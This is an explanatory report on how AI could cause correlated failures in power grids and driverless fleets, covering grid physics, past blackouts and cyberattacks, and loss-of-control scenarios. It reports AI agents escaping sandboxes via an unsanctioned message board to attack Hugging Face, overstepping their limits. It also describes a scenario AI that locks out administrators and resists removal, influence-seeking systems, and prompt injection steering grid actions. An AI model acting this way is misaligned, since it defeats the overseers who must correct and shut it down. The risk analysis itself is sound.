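Now suppose that the twenty substations belong to twenty small utilities, which have all bought the same AI agent from the same supplier, and each copy controls only one substation. On an afternoon hotter than any in the agent's training data, all twenty copies make the same mistake within the hour. The outage is as large as before, although no single copy had much authority. This kind of failure requires the same model to have a little authority at many sites, and a condition that affects all of them.

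Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count cascading failures across connected infrastructure as a systemic risk, in which many organisations share responsibility and none intended the result. Such failures are easy to miss in advance because each utility can test its own agent and find the risk acceptable, since a wrong decision at one substation affects only 25,000 people. No utility is responsible for assessing what happens if all the agents make wrong decisions at the same time.

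A shared model can also undermine the safeguards. Most safety plans rely on several layers of protection, so that one can fail without disaster. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that how well this works depends on how correlated the layers' failures are. Suppose one AI proposes switching orders and three others check them, each missing one dangerous order in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same dangerous order one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one model and make exactly the same mistakes, all three will miss one in ten, the same as a single checker. Even if only a tenth of each checker's mistakes come from a cause it shares with the others, all three will miss about one dangerous order in ninety.

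Agents built on the same model may also cooperate. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were running in separate sandboxes, which are isolated test environments. They still used an unsanctioned messaging board, and Fortune describes how they worked together on the attack through it. An engineer who has several agents check one another would normally rely on their separation, which failed in OpenAI's tests.

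### How dependence makes a shared failure worse

Christiano considered what would happen if this kind of failure hit a society that had handed most of its work to AI, which he called a correlated automation failure. He argued that developers keep whatever behaviour scores well in training, and that a system that seeks influence will score well too, because doing the job is a good way to gain influence. Such a system behaves properly as long as that helps it gain influence. Meanwhile, people automate more and more, until they could no longer recover if many systems failed together. The system then has less reason to cooperate, since it may do better after a collapse.

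The collapse would probably begin with a shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would meet conditions unlike those in their training and fail. Their failures would worsen the disturbance, pushing more systems into unfamiliar conditions, and frightened people would make further mistakes. Christiano found it hard to see how people could withstand this without a large and possibly expensive effort to depend less on brittle machines.

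Only part of this argument requires AI systems to seek influence. Brittle machines could fail in the same sequence, and parts of it already occurred with ordinary software in the grid and air traffic failures described earlier. The claim that AI systems would exploit our dependence is much less certain. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, though he thought it very plausible that it would happen by default. In the comments, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Shulman doubted that a world only partly under human control would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to fix the remaining problems, and that people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly all control.

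Christiano also worried that governments might not act until they had seen a clear warning, but that a society good at fixing small failures might never see a medium-sized one. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the people who investigated the attack, calls it "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. This is a personal view, and the claim that it might be the last is hard to defend from one incident. OpenAI's agents had given smaller warnings for weeks before the attack, and the problem was that nobody acted on them.

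Hendrycks and colleagues give another reason why people might not reduce their dependence on AI even after a warning. Once AI helps run a power grid, switching it off threatens the supply, so many people will be unwilling to do it. Competition also discourages cutting back, because a company that keeps slower human procedures may lose business to one that drops them. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI that makes itself necessary "selfish", even if it has no idea what a person is. The word is misleading, because their point is about how hard the AI is to do without, and a utility could depend just as heavily on a well-behaved program with fixed rules.

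In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs amplified ordinary market movements and a trillion dollars of share value vanished within minutes, though the market recovered quickly. The crash shows how machines can react to one another faster than people can step in. But it is a poor guide to the damage such reactions could do on a grid, because damaged equipment can't recover in an afternoon as share prices can.

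### Apollo's "state of vulnerability"

Researchers do not agree on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. The Apollo playbook, by Stix and colleagues, therefore concentrates on three things people can decide: the AI's deployment context, its affordances and its permissions. The deployment context is what job the AI does and where it does it. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is in a different context from one that picks targets for the same army. Affordances are the resources and opportunities the AI has for affecting the world.

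At a utility, an AI agent's affordances would include a data feed from the substations and a command line to the breakers. A rule that the agent may operate only one breaker at a time would limit its permissions. Stix and colleagues advise giving an AI only the affordances and permissions its task requires, and checking beforehand whether a fault could cascade into other systems. They class critical infrastructure as a high-stakes context because failures there are severe and may leave little time to respond.

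Stix and colleagues doubt these limits will last. As AI becomes more useful, companies and governments will have stronger reasons to give it wider access, and some future systems may be able to get access on their own. Either way, the researchers expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable AI has, or could get, enough access and resources to cause a loss of control once something triggers it.

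The trigger could be misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction. Their example of a malfunction is a rare string of characters that caused older language models to respond strangely. When asked what the string referred to, the model explained the word "distribute". Nobody knew about the fault until users stumbled on it. Stix and colleagues conclude that solving alignment would not be enough, since a system would also have to run without any such fault for its whole working life, and nobody could prove beforehand that it would. They call every deployment "a roll of the dice" and think it highly unlikely that society would never face a loss-of-control threat.

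Little has been written about how a loss of control over AI could affect infrastructure. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Two of the 12 involve critical infrastructure, and both come from one 2025 paper by Kalra and Boudreaux. One describes large power cuts. In the other, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Stix and colleagues call this a bounded loss of control because people can end it, although at great cost.

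### Does Apollo's conclusion follow?

If a state of vulnerability means one in which a spark would cause a loss of control, then part of the conclusion is true by definition. The argument also depends on such sparks being likely, and it moves too quickly from faults in general to faults that could cause a loss of control. A model that gives an odd answer about a string of characters has malfunctioned, but it has not escaped anyone's control. Most malfunctions would probably do some damage and then stop, or continue until an operator shut the system down. A loss of control requires a fault that also defeats attempts to correct it, which random faults seldom do.

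Saying that a loss of control will happen "eventually" also leaves out how likely it is in any given period. Suppose a system has a constant yearly chance of a fault serious enough to cause a loss of control. If that chance is one in a hundred, the probability of at least one such fault in fifty years is about 40%. If it is one in ten thousand, the probability is about 0.5%. Both systems would eventually fail, but a government would treat them very differently. Stix and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities, so their argument applies equally to both.

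The yearly chance doesn't have to stay constant either. If it started at one in a hundred and halved every year as engineers learned from mistakes, the total over all future years would stay below 2%. It could also rise as AI systems gain abilities and permissions. Stix and colleagues say the risk must be reassessed whenever a system or its surroundings change. That is good advice, but it doesn't show that the total risk approaches certainty.

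At one step they argue that, as a precaution, people should assume a system will fail because nobody can prove it safe. That may be a sensible rule for a utility deciding whether to connect an agent to its breakers, but it doesn't show how likely failure is. They also allow that good safeguards could hold off the danger indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it will almost certainly arrive. Dung and Mai's point about correlated failures is a better reason to doubt such safeguards, because it explains how several layers could fail together.

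The argument better supports a more modest conclusion, that an AI with wide permissions over physical equipment will probably make a serious mistake at some point, even if its intentions are good. A brief loss of control is enough to matter, because a single wrong order could cut off half a million people even if staff disconnected the AI a minute later.

### Must capability, access and motive coincide?

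A sceptic can object that all these routes depend on too many conditions being met at once. To wreck a power grid, an AI would need the ability to do it, access to the controls, and a motive. Today's most capable models are mostly not connected to grid controls, while the models that help run grids tend to be narrow forecasting tools with no aims of their own. If each condition had an independent one-in-ten chance of being met, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. Stix and colleagues themselves noted in 2025 that experts considered AI not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control.

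Multiplying the chances is only right if the conditions are independent, and they probably aren't, because operators gain more from giving an AI access as it becomes more capable. Suppose the chance that an AI is capable enough is still one in ten, but operators give a capable AI access half the time. With a one-in-ten chance of a motive, the combined chance is one in two hundred, five times the sceptic's figure. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate how much the risk depends on what operators decide to connect.

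Some routes don't need all three conditions. An AI that already controls the breakers doesn't need to hack anything, and a malfunction can cause harm without a motive. When a company widens an AI's permissions, it gives the AI access that an outside attacker would have to break in to get. The Hugging Face attack also weakens the sceptic's argument about motive, because wanting to score well on a test was apparently enough to motivate a break-in.

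The objection is still strong against the worst scenarios. To do deliberate and lasting damage across a country, an AI would have to understand many kinds of equipment, gain access to them, and keep going while engineers tried to stop it. Nothing OpenAI's agents did comes close to this. The objection is much weaker against a single large accident, which wide permissions and one bad decision could be enough to cause.

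AI mostly gives advice on power grids and is still rarely allowed to control equipment itself. In driverless cars, people already let software do the driving.

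## How does a disturbance on the power grid become a long blackout?

Suppose again that working breakers open at twenty substations on a hot afternoon. If the equipment is undamaged and the rest of the grid keeps running, staff can disconnect whatever sent the orders, close the breakers and restore power to all half a million people within hours. The blackout lasts much longer only if the disturbance spreads before automatic defences contain it, or if something delays the restart.

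### Why supply and demand must match at every moment

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy. When customers suddenly draw more power than the power stations feed in, the difference comes at first from the energy of the generators' heavy spinning rotors, which turn in step across the whole grid. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, in Europe and 60 in North America. A shortage of power slows the rotors and lowers the frequency, and a surplus does the opposite.

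Generators tolerate only small changes in frequency. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) reports that running below the normal frequency for long severely damages them, so protective relays disconnect them once the frequency falls below a threshold. Each disconnection worsens the power shortage for the generators that remain.

After a sudden loss of supply, the frequency starts to fall at this rate:

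rate = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power, and S is the combined capacity of the running generators. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the rotors could supply that much power from their motion alone.

If a 50 Hz grid with 30 gigawatts of generators running and an H of 3 seconds suddenly loses 3 gigawatts, its frequency starts to fall at 50 × 3 / (2 × 3 × 30), or about 0.83 Hz a second. The rotors hold 3 × 30 = 90 gigajoules and lose 3 gigajoules each second, a thirtieth of the total. The formula has a 2 in it because a rotor's energy depends on the square of its speed, so the speed falls only half as fast, by a sixtieth each second, and a sixtieth of 50 Hz is about 0.83 Hz.

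If nothing responded, the frequency would fall to 49 Hz in 1.2 seconds and to 47.5 Hz, where many European generators disconnect, in 3 seconds. No dispatcher could do anything useful in that time. In practice, the generators' own controllers start to raise output within seconds, and batteries can act faster.

A bigger grid gives them more time. The same 3-gigawatt loss on a 300-gigawatt grid, roughly the size of continental Europe's, lowers the frequency by only 0.083 Hz a second. European operators plan for a sudden loss of that size. In full sun, a fault at one of the larger inverter manufacturers in DNV's study could cause a loss that large, and a fault shared by two could cause a larger one.

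Solar panels and batteries have no rotors, so H tends to fall as they replace conventional power stations, unless their electronics are set up to imitate inertia. Halving H doubles the rate at which the grid's frequency falls. According to *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (2025), operators keep a certain amount of inertia on the grid so that they have time to bring more generation online.

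### Automatic load shedding

If the generators cannot make up the shortage in time, relays at substations cut off customers in blocks as the frequency falls. Continental European grids start doing this at 49 Hz and can disconnect nearly half of demand by the time the frequency reaches 48 Hz. In the example above, disconnecting a tenth of demand would restore the balance and keep the power on for everyone else. These relays follow fixed logic and act without human approval, which makes them the closest thing a whole grid has to an independent safety layer.

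Load shedding works less well in a district full of rooftop solar panels, because cutting off the district also removes the panels' output. Load shedding also helps only if power really is short. If an AI agent mistook ordinary demand for an emergency, as in Gartner's example, and cut off 3 gigawatts of customers from the healthy 30-gigawatt grid, the frequency would rise at 0.83 Hz a second. The generators would throttle back, but if they were too slow, some would disconnect to avoid damage, leaving the grid with a real shortage.

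### Overloaded lines and the 2003 blackout

A grid with enough power can still fail if some of its lines are overloaded. Power divides among all the available lines according to the laws of physics, so operators can't send it down one chosen line.

Suppose three identical lines bring 1,800 megawatts into a city. Each carries 600 megawatts and can carry up to 1,000. If one trips (its relay disconnects it), the other two carry 900 each and the city still gets all its power. If a second line trips before the operators have reduced the flow, the last line is overloaded with all 1,800 and trips too.

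This small grid meets the usual reliability standard, N−1, which requires a grid to keep working normally after any single component fails. Control rooms check this by simulating each failure separately. ERCOT does so every 5 minutes, and NERC requires it at least every 30 minutes, according to *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024). Twenty substations failing together goes far beyond what the standard covers. *Destabilizing Power Grid* adds that operators' lists of events to prepare for often leave out malicious actors. The lists presumably leave out misaligned AI too.

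On 14 August 2003, overloaded lines in Ohio started a cascade that cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint American and Canadian task force found that a software fault had silenced the control-room alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, nearly two hours earlier. A backup server took over the stalled program and soon failed as well. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped, and their power moved to other lines. The operators didn't realise how bad things were and did not cut demand. Shortly after 4 p.m. another important line overloaded and tripped, and most of the remaining cascade took about seven minutes.

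The task force concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line tripped could have prevented the blackout. The cascade cut off some 61,800 megawatts, about forty times as much. The software caused harm by leaving people uninformed, not by mistakenly opening a breaker. An AI could cause the same kind of harm by giving false reassurance.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

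Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the collapse to rising voltage. Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure on the lines, and power plants disconnect when it gets too high because it damages equipment. Some of the plants that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected.

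By the time the frequency fell and load shedding began, the grid could no longer be saved. Load shedding may make this kind of failure worse, because lightly loaded lines tend to push the voltage up. The panel described the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe, so an AI trained on records of earlier European blackouts would have had no similar example to learn from. Spain's investigation found no evidence of a cyberattack.

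### Restarting from black

Most large power plants need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. After a total collapse, operators therefore begin what engineers call a black start, using a few plants that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric dams with batteries or a small diesel engine. They use these to start larger plants, connect customers around them, and gradually join the separately powered areas.

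Restoring power is slow because operators have to add customers in small blocks and let the generators settle each time. Suppose an island has 600 megawatts of generators running and the same H of 3 seconds. By the frequency formula, connecting a district that draws 60 megawatts makes the frequency fall by 0.83 Hz per second, the same rate as after the loss of 3 gigawatts on the large grid. A district also draws more than usual at first, because all its refrigerators and heaters start at once.

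Spain and Portugal had intact equipment, and France and Morocco could send them power. Portugal's transmission network was working again shortly after midnight and Spain's by about four in the morning, less than sixteen hours after the collapse.

Restarting the grid gets harder when the failure spreads to the equipment that staff need for the restart. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how Italy's 2003 blackout spread from the grid to the communications network, and how the two networks' dependence on each other amplified the cascade. Substations and phone masts usually have batteries, but these run down within hours. Crews work much more slowly when they can't see a substation's state on a screen or phone someone who is there.

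### Why damaged transformers turn days into months

In the Iberian blackout, the protective equipment at least preserved the machines. A generator or transformer that disconnects in time is ready to use again. If it burns out, the repair time depends on how quickly factories can fix or replace it.

Large transformers, which raise and lower voltage at power plants and substations, can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. In 2024 the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council put the wait for a large one at 80 to 210 weeks. During that wait, operators can reroute power, move spare units and ration what remains, so a city that has lost two of its three main transformers might still get electricity for several hours a day. In the formula for harm given earlier, n × (e + c × T), transformer damage makes T much longer, while rationing lowers c, the loss per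 hour.

Damage to one site usually doesn't cause a wide blackout. According to the National Academies, attackers damaged 17 transformers at a California substation in 2013. The operator avoided a large outage by rerouting power, although repairs took nearly a month. To black out a region for months, someone or something would have to damage many such sites before anyone could protect the rest.

### What attackers have done to power grids so far

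In December 2015, hackers opened breakers at about thirty substations on Ukraine's grid and cut off some 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A year later, an attack on one transmission substation near Kyiv cut off roughly a fifth of the city's demand for about an hour. This time, malicious software itself sent the commands to the breakers. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had probably meant to damage equipment too, but had made errors in their software.

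The attack on Poland in December 2025 covered many more sites and caused no blackout. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, counted at least thirty wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers among the targets. The attackers damaged control equipment and cut the farms' communications with the grid operator, but the farms kept generating. *GRID-MRI* (2026) bases tests on this attack, using a model grid with nine solar plants. The mildest case affects the output of a single 190-megawatt plant. The worst removes all nine, or 1,540 megawatts, and assumes an attacker with unlimited resources.

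In 2026, hackers reportedly linked to Iran shut down a British power plant for four days, according to Indian Defense News' *The UK Power-Grid Cyberattack Sends A Stark Warning To India* (2026). The plant was too small for the shutdown to endanger the wider grid. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) also found that the year's attacks on utilities appeared to have caused only limited disruption. As of McDonnell's March report, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

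Crews in Ukraine limited the damage by going to the equipment and running the network by hand. If a utility's staff had lost that skill, the same attack could turn what would have been a six-hour outage into a much longer one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that human operators are both a non-digital barrier between an attacker and the physical effect and a means of recovery, and that giving more of their work to AI could weaken both.

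### Could hijacked household appliances black out a grid?

An attacker could also disturb electricity demand without attacking the utilities. Soltan and his co-authors simulated an attacker switching on many internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters at once.

In a small model of the grid in the western United States, a 30% jump in demand made every generator disconnect. Switching on about 90,000 air conditioners was enough to cause that jump. At one kilowatt each, they draw 90 megawatts, so total demand in the model must have been about 300 megawatts. The same 30% jump on a 30-gigawatt grid would take nine million air conditioners.

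The result for Poland was more worrying. Starting from the 2008 summer peak, a 1% rise in demand overloaded some lines and set off a cascade in which 263 lines failed and 86% of demand lost its supply. Raising demand that much would take about 210,000 air conditioners, equivalent to one each in 1.5% of Polish households.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) repeated the exercise in *Not Everything Is Dark and Gloomy* with a detailed model of a large North American grid, including its protective systems. They found that such an attack could force some load shedding or split the grid into parts, but that causing a complete blackout would be very hard. Lujo Bauer, Larry Pileggi and Vyas Sekar of Carnegie Mellon University report that later work found no effect from a 1% rise in demand and only a minimal one from 10%. (They give the original finding as 2%, while Soltan and colleagues' own figure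 is 1%.)

The Carnegie Mellon researchers blame the models for much of this disagreement. Many studies use grids that don't meet the N−1 standard or have too little reserve, and many leave out automatic load shedding or simulate it wrongly. The Polish result looks suspicious for this reason. Demand forecasts are often wrong by 1%, so a grid that fragile should have collapsed without any attacker. But the researchers also found that most studies understate the harm in one respect, because they consider a grid on a normal day rather than one already weakened by a storm or broken generators. When they surveyed 18 specialists about four kinds of attack, the answers varied widely and average confidence was below 25% on many estimates.

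Attackers can evidently take control of many appliances at once. In October 2026 hackers took over refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets overnight and heated some units to about 50°C, according to Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*, which found no confirmed evidence that AI was involved. Obsolete's *Will AI Break the Internet?* reports that similar attacks then hit freezers in six more countries. It is less clear that attackers could collapse a grid by hijacking many appliances.

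*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the stronger claim that hijacked thermostats switching on and off every few minutes could burn out transformers. An outage caused by burned-out transformers might last months. But transformers have relays to disconnect them before they burn out, and the results from *BlackIoT* are mainly about generators and lines disconnecting. The evidence that appliance attacks could cause even short blackouts is disputed, and the evidence that they could cause long ones is weaker.

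### GovAI's $100 billion scenario

GovAI, a research centre that studies the governance of AI, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that a catastrophic AI-enabled attack, one causing $100 billion of economic damage, would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. In 2015, Lloyd's of London imagined a similar blackout in which 93 million people in 15 states lost power (Fortune, 2015).

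GovAI estimates that this is about ten thousand times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure.

| Event | Without power | For how long | Approximate person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers | up to 6 hours | 0.06 million |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | nearly 60 million people | up to 16 hours | at most 40 million |
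| US and Canada, 2003 | 50 million people | up to 4 days | 50 million, if the average was one day |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million people | a week | 700 million |

The scenario is about 12,000 times the size of the Ukrainian outage. A customer is often a whole household, so counting people instead would lower that ratio, but it would still be in the thousands.

GovAI examined whether an attacker could cause such a blackout by physically damaging critical equipment, or by starting a cascade and then keeping the grid from recovering. It found no single technical problem that makes either method impossible. The limit seems to be operational, because the attacker would have to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models an attack on a utility with 7 to 9 million customers, in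 which about a million of them lose power. At around two and a half people per customer, GovAI's scenario would need about forty attacks of that size at once, and the effects would have to last a week.

Some AI companies and governments plan to add costly safeguards once a model passes a defined level of capability. GovAI considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for safeguards aimed at that scenario alone. An AI that could help less skilled attackers cause that much damage would probably be more dangerous in other fields first. Leading states may already be able to cause such damage, but outside wartime they seem to hold back for fear of retaliation or escalation, so it is unclear how much AI help would change the risk from them.

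GovAI considers $10 billion attacks "qualitatively easier" and thinks they may be more useful as thresholds. At the same cost per person-day, about $140, a $10 billion blackout would be about 70 million person-days, slightly more than the 2003 blackout. This comparison is rough, because the cost per person-day probably rises the longer an outage lasts. Still, a software fault and overgrown trees caused a blackout of roughly this size in 2003 without any attacker, which supports GovAI's judgement.

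The Center for AI Safety argues that AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish without human help could be a new superweapon, with a potential for harm comparable to nuclear weapons. GovAI's John Halstead is less alarmed, and told Transformer in *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that the past damage from cyberattacks "just doesn't seem all that big". Past damage is good evidence about human attackers with human resources, but weaker evidence about attackers who can do things no one could do before.

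### What changes if the attacker is an AI with many copies?

Human attackers need more skilled staff for every extra target. If coordinating hundreds of targets is what limits them, AI could loosen that limit, because it can add targets by running more copies of itself with more computing power.

There is some evidence that AI already makes cyberattacks easier to carry out. Anthropic reported that in September 2025 it had detected a spying campaign, probably backed by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty targets. OpenAI's agents coordinated in far greater numbers when they attacked Hugging Face. Oil Review's *ШІ прискорює пошук вразливостей енергосистеми для малих хакерських груп* (2026) reports that, according to Britain's energy minister, Michael Shanks, AI now lets small groups find weaknesses that once took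 a state's resources and sometimes years to find.

None of these cases involved controlling physical equipment at dozens of sites. Copies of an AI can read the same manuals, but utilities own equipment of different ages and makes, often with local changes that no manual records. If the copies share a wrong belief about a type of relay, they will fail at every site that has it. They also can't easily practise on real substations without being noticed. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* counts more than 7,000 power plants in the continental United States, spread over three independent grids, so a collapse in one would not automatically bring down the other two.

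Attacking more targets also makes it harder to stay hidden. Suppose each break-in has a 2% chance of alerting the defenders before the attack begins. If those chances are independent, 100 break-ins have about an 87% chance of raising at least one alarm. Copies of one AI model would probably behave alike, so their chances of being discovered would not be independent. The defenders might miss all of them, but once they recognised one, they would know what to look for everywhere else.

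GovAI's point about retaliation applies poorly to a misaligned AI. States know the risks of attacking the United States directly, former National Security Agency head Paul Nakasone told Axios, but a misaligned AI has no territory or population to protect. It might still hold back because its own computers need electricity, though an agent fixed on a narrow goal may not take that into account. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expects a major attack to hit only a few targets or one industry, because "it makes no sense to burn the resources of the ultimate offense on everything". That reasoning assumes scarce resources, so it applies less to inexpensive copies of an AI. However, an undisclosed software flaw loses much of its value once any attacker, human or AI, has used it.

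The strongest remaining obstacle for a misbehaving AI is probably keeping the power off for a week. Starting a cascade may take seconds, but keeping 100 million people without power that long means defeating thousands of engineers who can unplug computers, drive to substations and work by hand. Running more copies of the AI doesn't help much against someone closing a breaker manually, unless the equipment is already damaged.

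### What changes if the AI already has permission?

GovAI's analysis concerns attackers who first have to break in. An AI that already runs part of the grid doesn't have to, and if it works for a large operator, one of its decisions can have the same effect as dozens of coordinated attacks. An outside attacker might also try to act through the AI. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns that hidden instructions in the material a language model reads could lead it to recommend or take unsafe actions on a power grid.

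Even so, permissions give an AI less control than they seem to. The largest American grid operator, PJM, coordinates the electricity supply for about 67 million people, fewer than GovAI's scenario requires, and it does not operate every local breaker in its area. An AI with full authority over PJM's dispatch could perhaps start a cascade that spread beyond PJM's borders. But once staff disconnected the AI, it would have trouble keeping the power off unless the cascade had damaged equipment or the AI had also locked out the administrators, as happens in one scenario in *The Loss of Control Playbook*.

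An AI's permissions therefore matter most for blackouts like those of 2003 and 2025, which affected tens of millions of people for a day or so. A malfunctioning AI might cause one if it had wide authority on a day when the grid was already under strain. For a blackout to last a week or more, equipment would also have to be damaged or operators would have to be unable to fall back on manual control. A national grid has some protection against that because its owners and equipment are varied, much more so than those of a driverless fleet.

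## How large are driverless fleets, and who can send them commands?

One company usually owns every car in a driverless fleet, knows which software each one runs, and can replace that software without asking anyone. The largest American fleet belongs to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo recalled 4,488 cars in November 2026, apparently its entire driverless fleet.

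### Counting the cars

Recalls are a convenient way to count driverless cars. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It must do so even if it has already fixed every car by wireless update, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*.

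The number of Waymo cars covered by each recall grew tenfold in under three years. A February 2024 recall covered 444 cars, according to *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists 672 that June, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 running software from before November 2024. The number reached 3,067 in December 2025 and 4,488 eleven months later, as growth slowed to a little under 50% over those eleven months. The counts aren't perfectly comparable, because each covers only cars with the affected software, and only the latest includes Waymo's sixth-generation system.

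Waymo claimed more than 400,000 rides a week in its February 2026 funding announcement, *Accelerating our global growth*. It announced 500,000 in late March and was still claiming "over half a million" in November, according to FutureSearch's *What will Waymo or Alphabet report as the weekly paid ride figure*. The real number has probably grown, because the fleet's driverless mileage rose from about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter to 6 million in late November, and the service expanded to 15 cities. More than 1,000 of the cars are in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

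Waymo's fleet drives 6 million miles a week, which is about 0.01% of all driving in the United States. The average Waymo car covers about 190 miles a day, several times as far as a typical private car.

China has the other large fleets. Baidu said in 2025 that its Apollo Go service had more than 1,000 driverless cars, and by that autumn the service was providing over 250,000 driverless rides a week. In late 2025, Pony.ai reported 961 cars and WeRide reported about 750 robotaxis. Pony.ai planned to have more than 3,000 cars by the end of 2026. It and Uber also plan to put 2,000 robotaxis on European roads, according to a headline in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Even if all three Chinese fleets had tripled since those counts, they and Waymo would have fewer than 15,000 cars in total.

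The remaining fleets are smaller or newer. Amazon's Zoox recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and has since launched its purpose-built Cybercab there. NHTSA opened an investigation the day after the Cybercab launch, according to the Los Angeles Times. Aurora started running driverless lorries between Dallas and Houston in 2025 and hoped to have more than 200 by the end of 2026. There are far fewer driverless lorries than driverless cars, but a loaded American lorry can weigh 36 tonnes, so it has about eighteen times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at the same speed.

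### Privately owned cars

Far more private cars than driverless ones can receive software over a network. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to change Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and updated them over the air. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas with a more advanced system, which steers and brakes on city streets while the driver supervises. That is more than 600 times the size of Waymo's fleet. Most other large carmakers also send updates over the air, though on some models these can change only the screen and the maps.

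Private cars are parked about 95% of the time, which leaves about 145,000 of the 2.9 million on the road at once. Unlike Waymo's cars, these have a driver who can brake, provided that she is paying attention and the software doesn't prevent it. Differences in hardware and in when owners install updates also offer some protection. For now, a single fault could still affect more cars that people think of as ordinary than driverless ones, although a driverless fleet would probably be easier to disrupt completely.

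### Who can move a car, and who can only advise it?

The software on board a driverless car steers and brakes many times a second, and the car can keep driving for a while if it loses its connection. The company's servers can give the car a destination, close roads to it, respond to its requests for guidance or replace its driving software.

| Link in the chain | Effect on a car | Cars it can reach at once |
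|---|---|---|
| Driving software on board | Moves and stops it directly | One |
| Fleet dispatch | Moves it by giving it a destination; can take it out of service | All |
| Maps and operating limits | Advise it about the road; can keep it off some roads or out of bad weather | All |
| Remote assistance | Usually advises it; at some companies staff can also drive it | One or a few per assistant |
| Over-the-air updates | Change how it moves and stops | All |

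A dispatch program matches cars with passengers and sends idle cars to a depot or a busy district. It chooses where a car goes, and the software on board works out how to get there. If an AI agent at the company had permission only to dispatch cars and malfunctioned, it could send 500 of them to the same junction and jam the area, but each car would still brake for pedestrians. An agent that could also publish driving software could disable that braking.

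Waymo's cars compare what their sensors detect with a detailed map. In Waymo's June 2024 recall, the defective item was the software and the map together. Changing maps and operating limits is also a quick way to keep cars out of trouble. In spring 2026 Waymo found that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had no permanent fix yet, so it tightened the weather limits and changed the maps. Every affected car had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA.

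In remote assistance, staff at a distance respond to requests for guidance that a driverless car sends when its software is uncertain. Waymo said in a 2024 post that its staff can point out a closed lane or propose a path, but that the software on board makes the final decision and stays in control throughout. Zoox describes its system similarly. By contrast, Baidu has described a service in which staff can drive a car over a 5G connection in an emergency, and Tesla wrote in a 2024 job advertisement that it needed to be able to "access and control" its cars remotely.

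These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders have had few chances to check them. But even staff who can drive a car remotely can handle only a few cars at a time, which limits how much damage one person's mistake can do. If a company replaced its remote assistants with a single AI model, the model could give the same wrong answer to every car that sent it the same question.

Software updates are the most powerful link because they can change how a car responds to all the others. A car that rejects a dangerous path from a remote assistant does so only because its current software is written to do that.

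### Waymo's school bus recall

In Waymo's software recalls, the estimated share of cars with the defect is normally 100%, whereas a bad batch of bolts may affect only a few percent of the cars recalled for it.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the clearest account of how such a flaw arises. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove past it. Neither the older feature nor the new prediction method was dangerous without the other.

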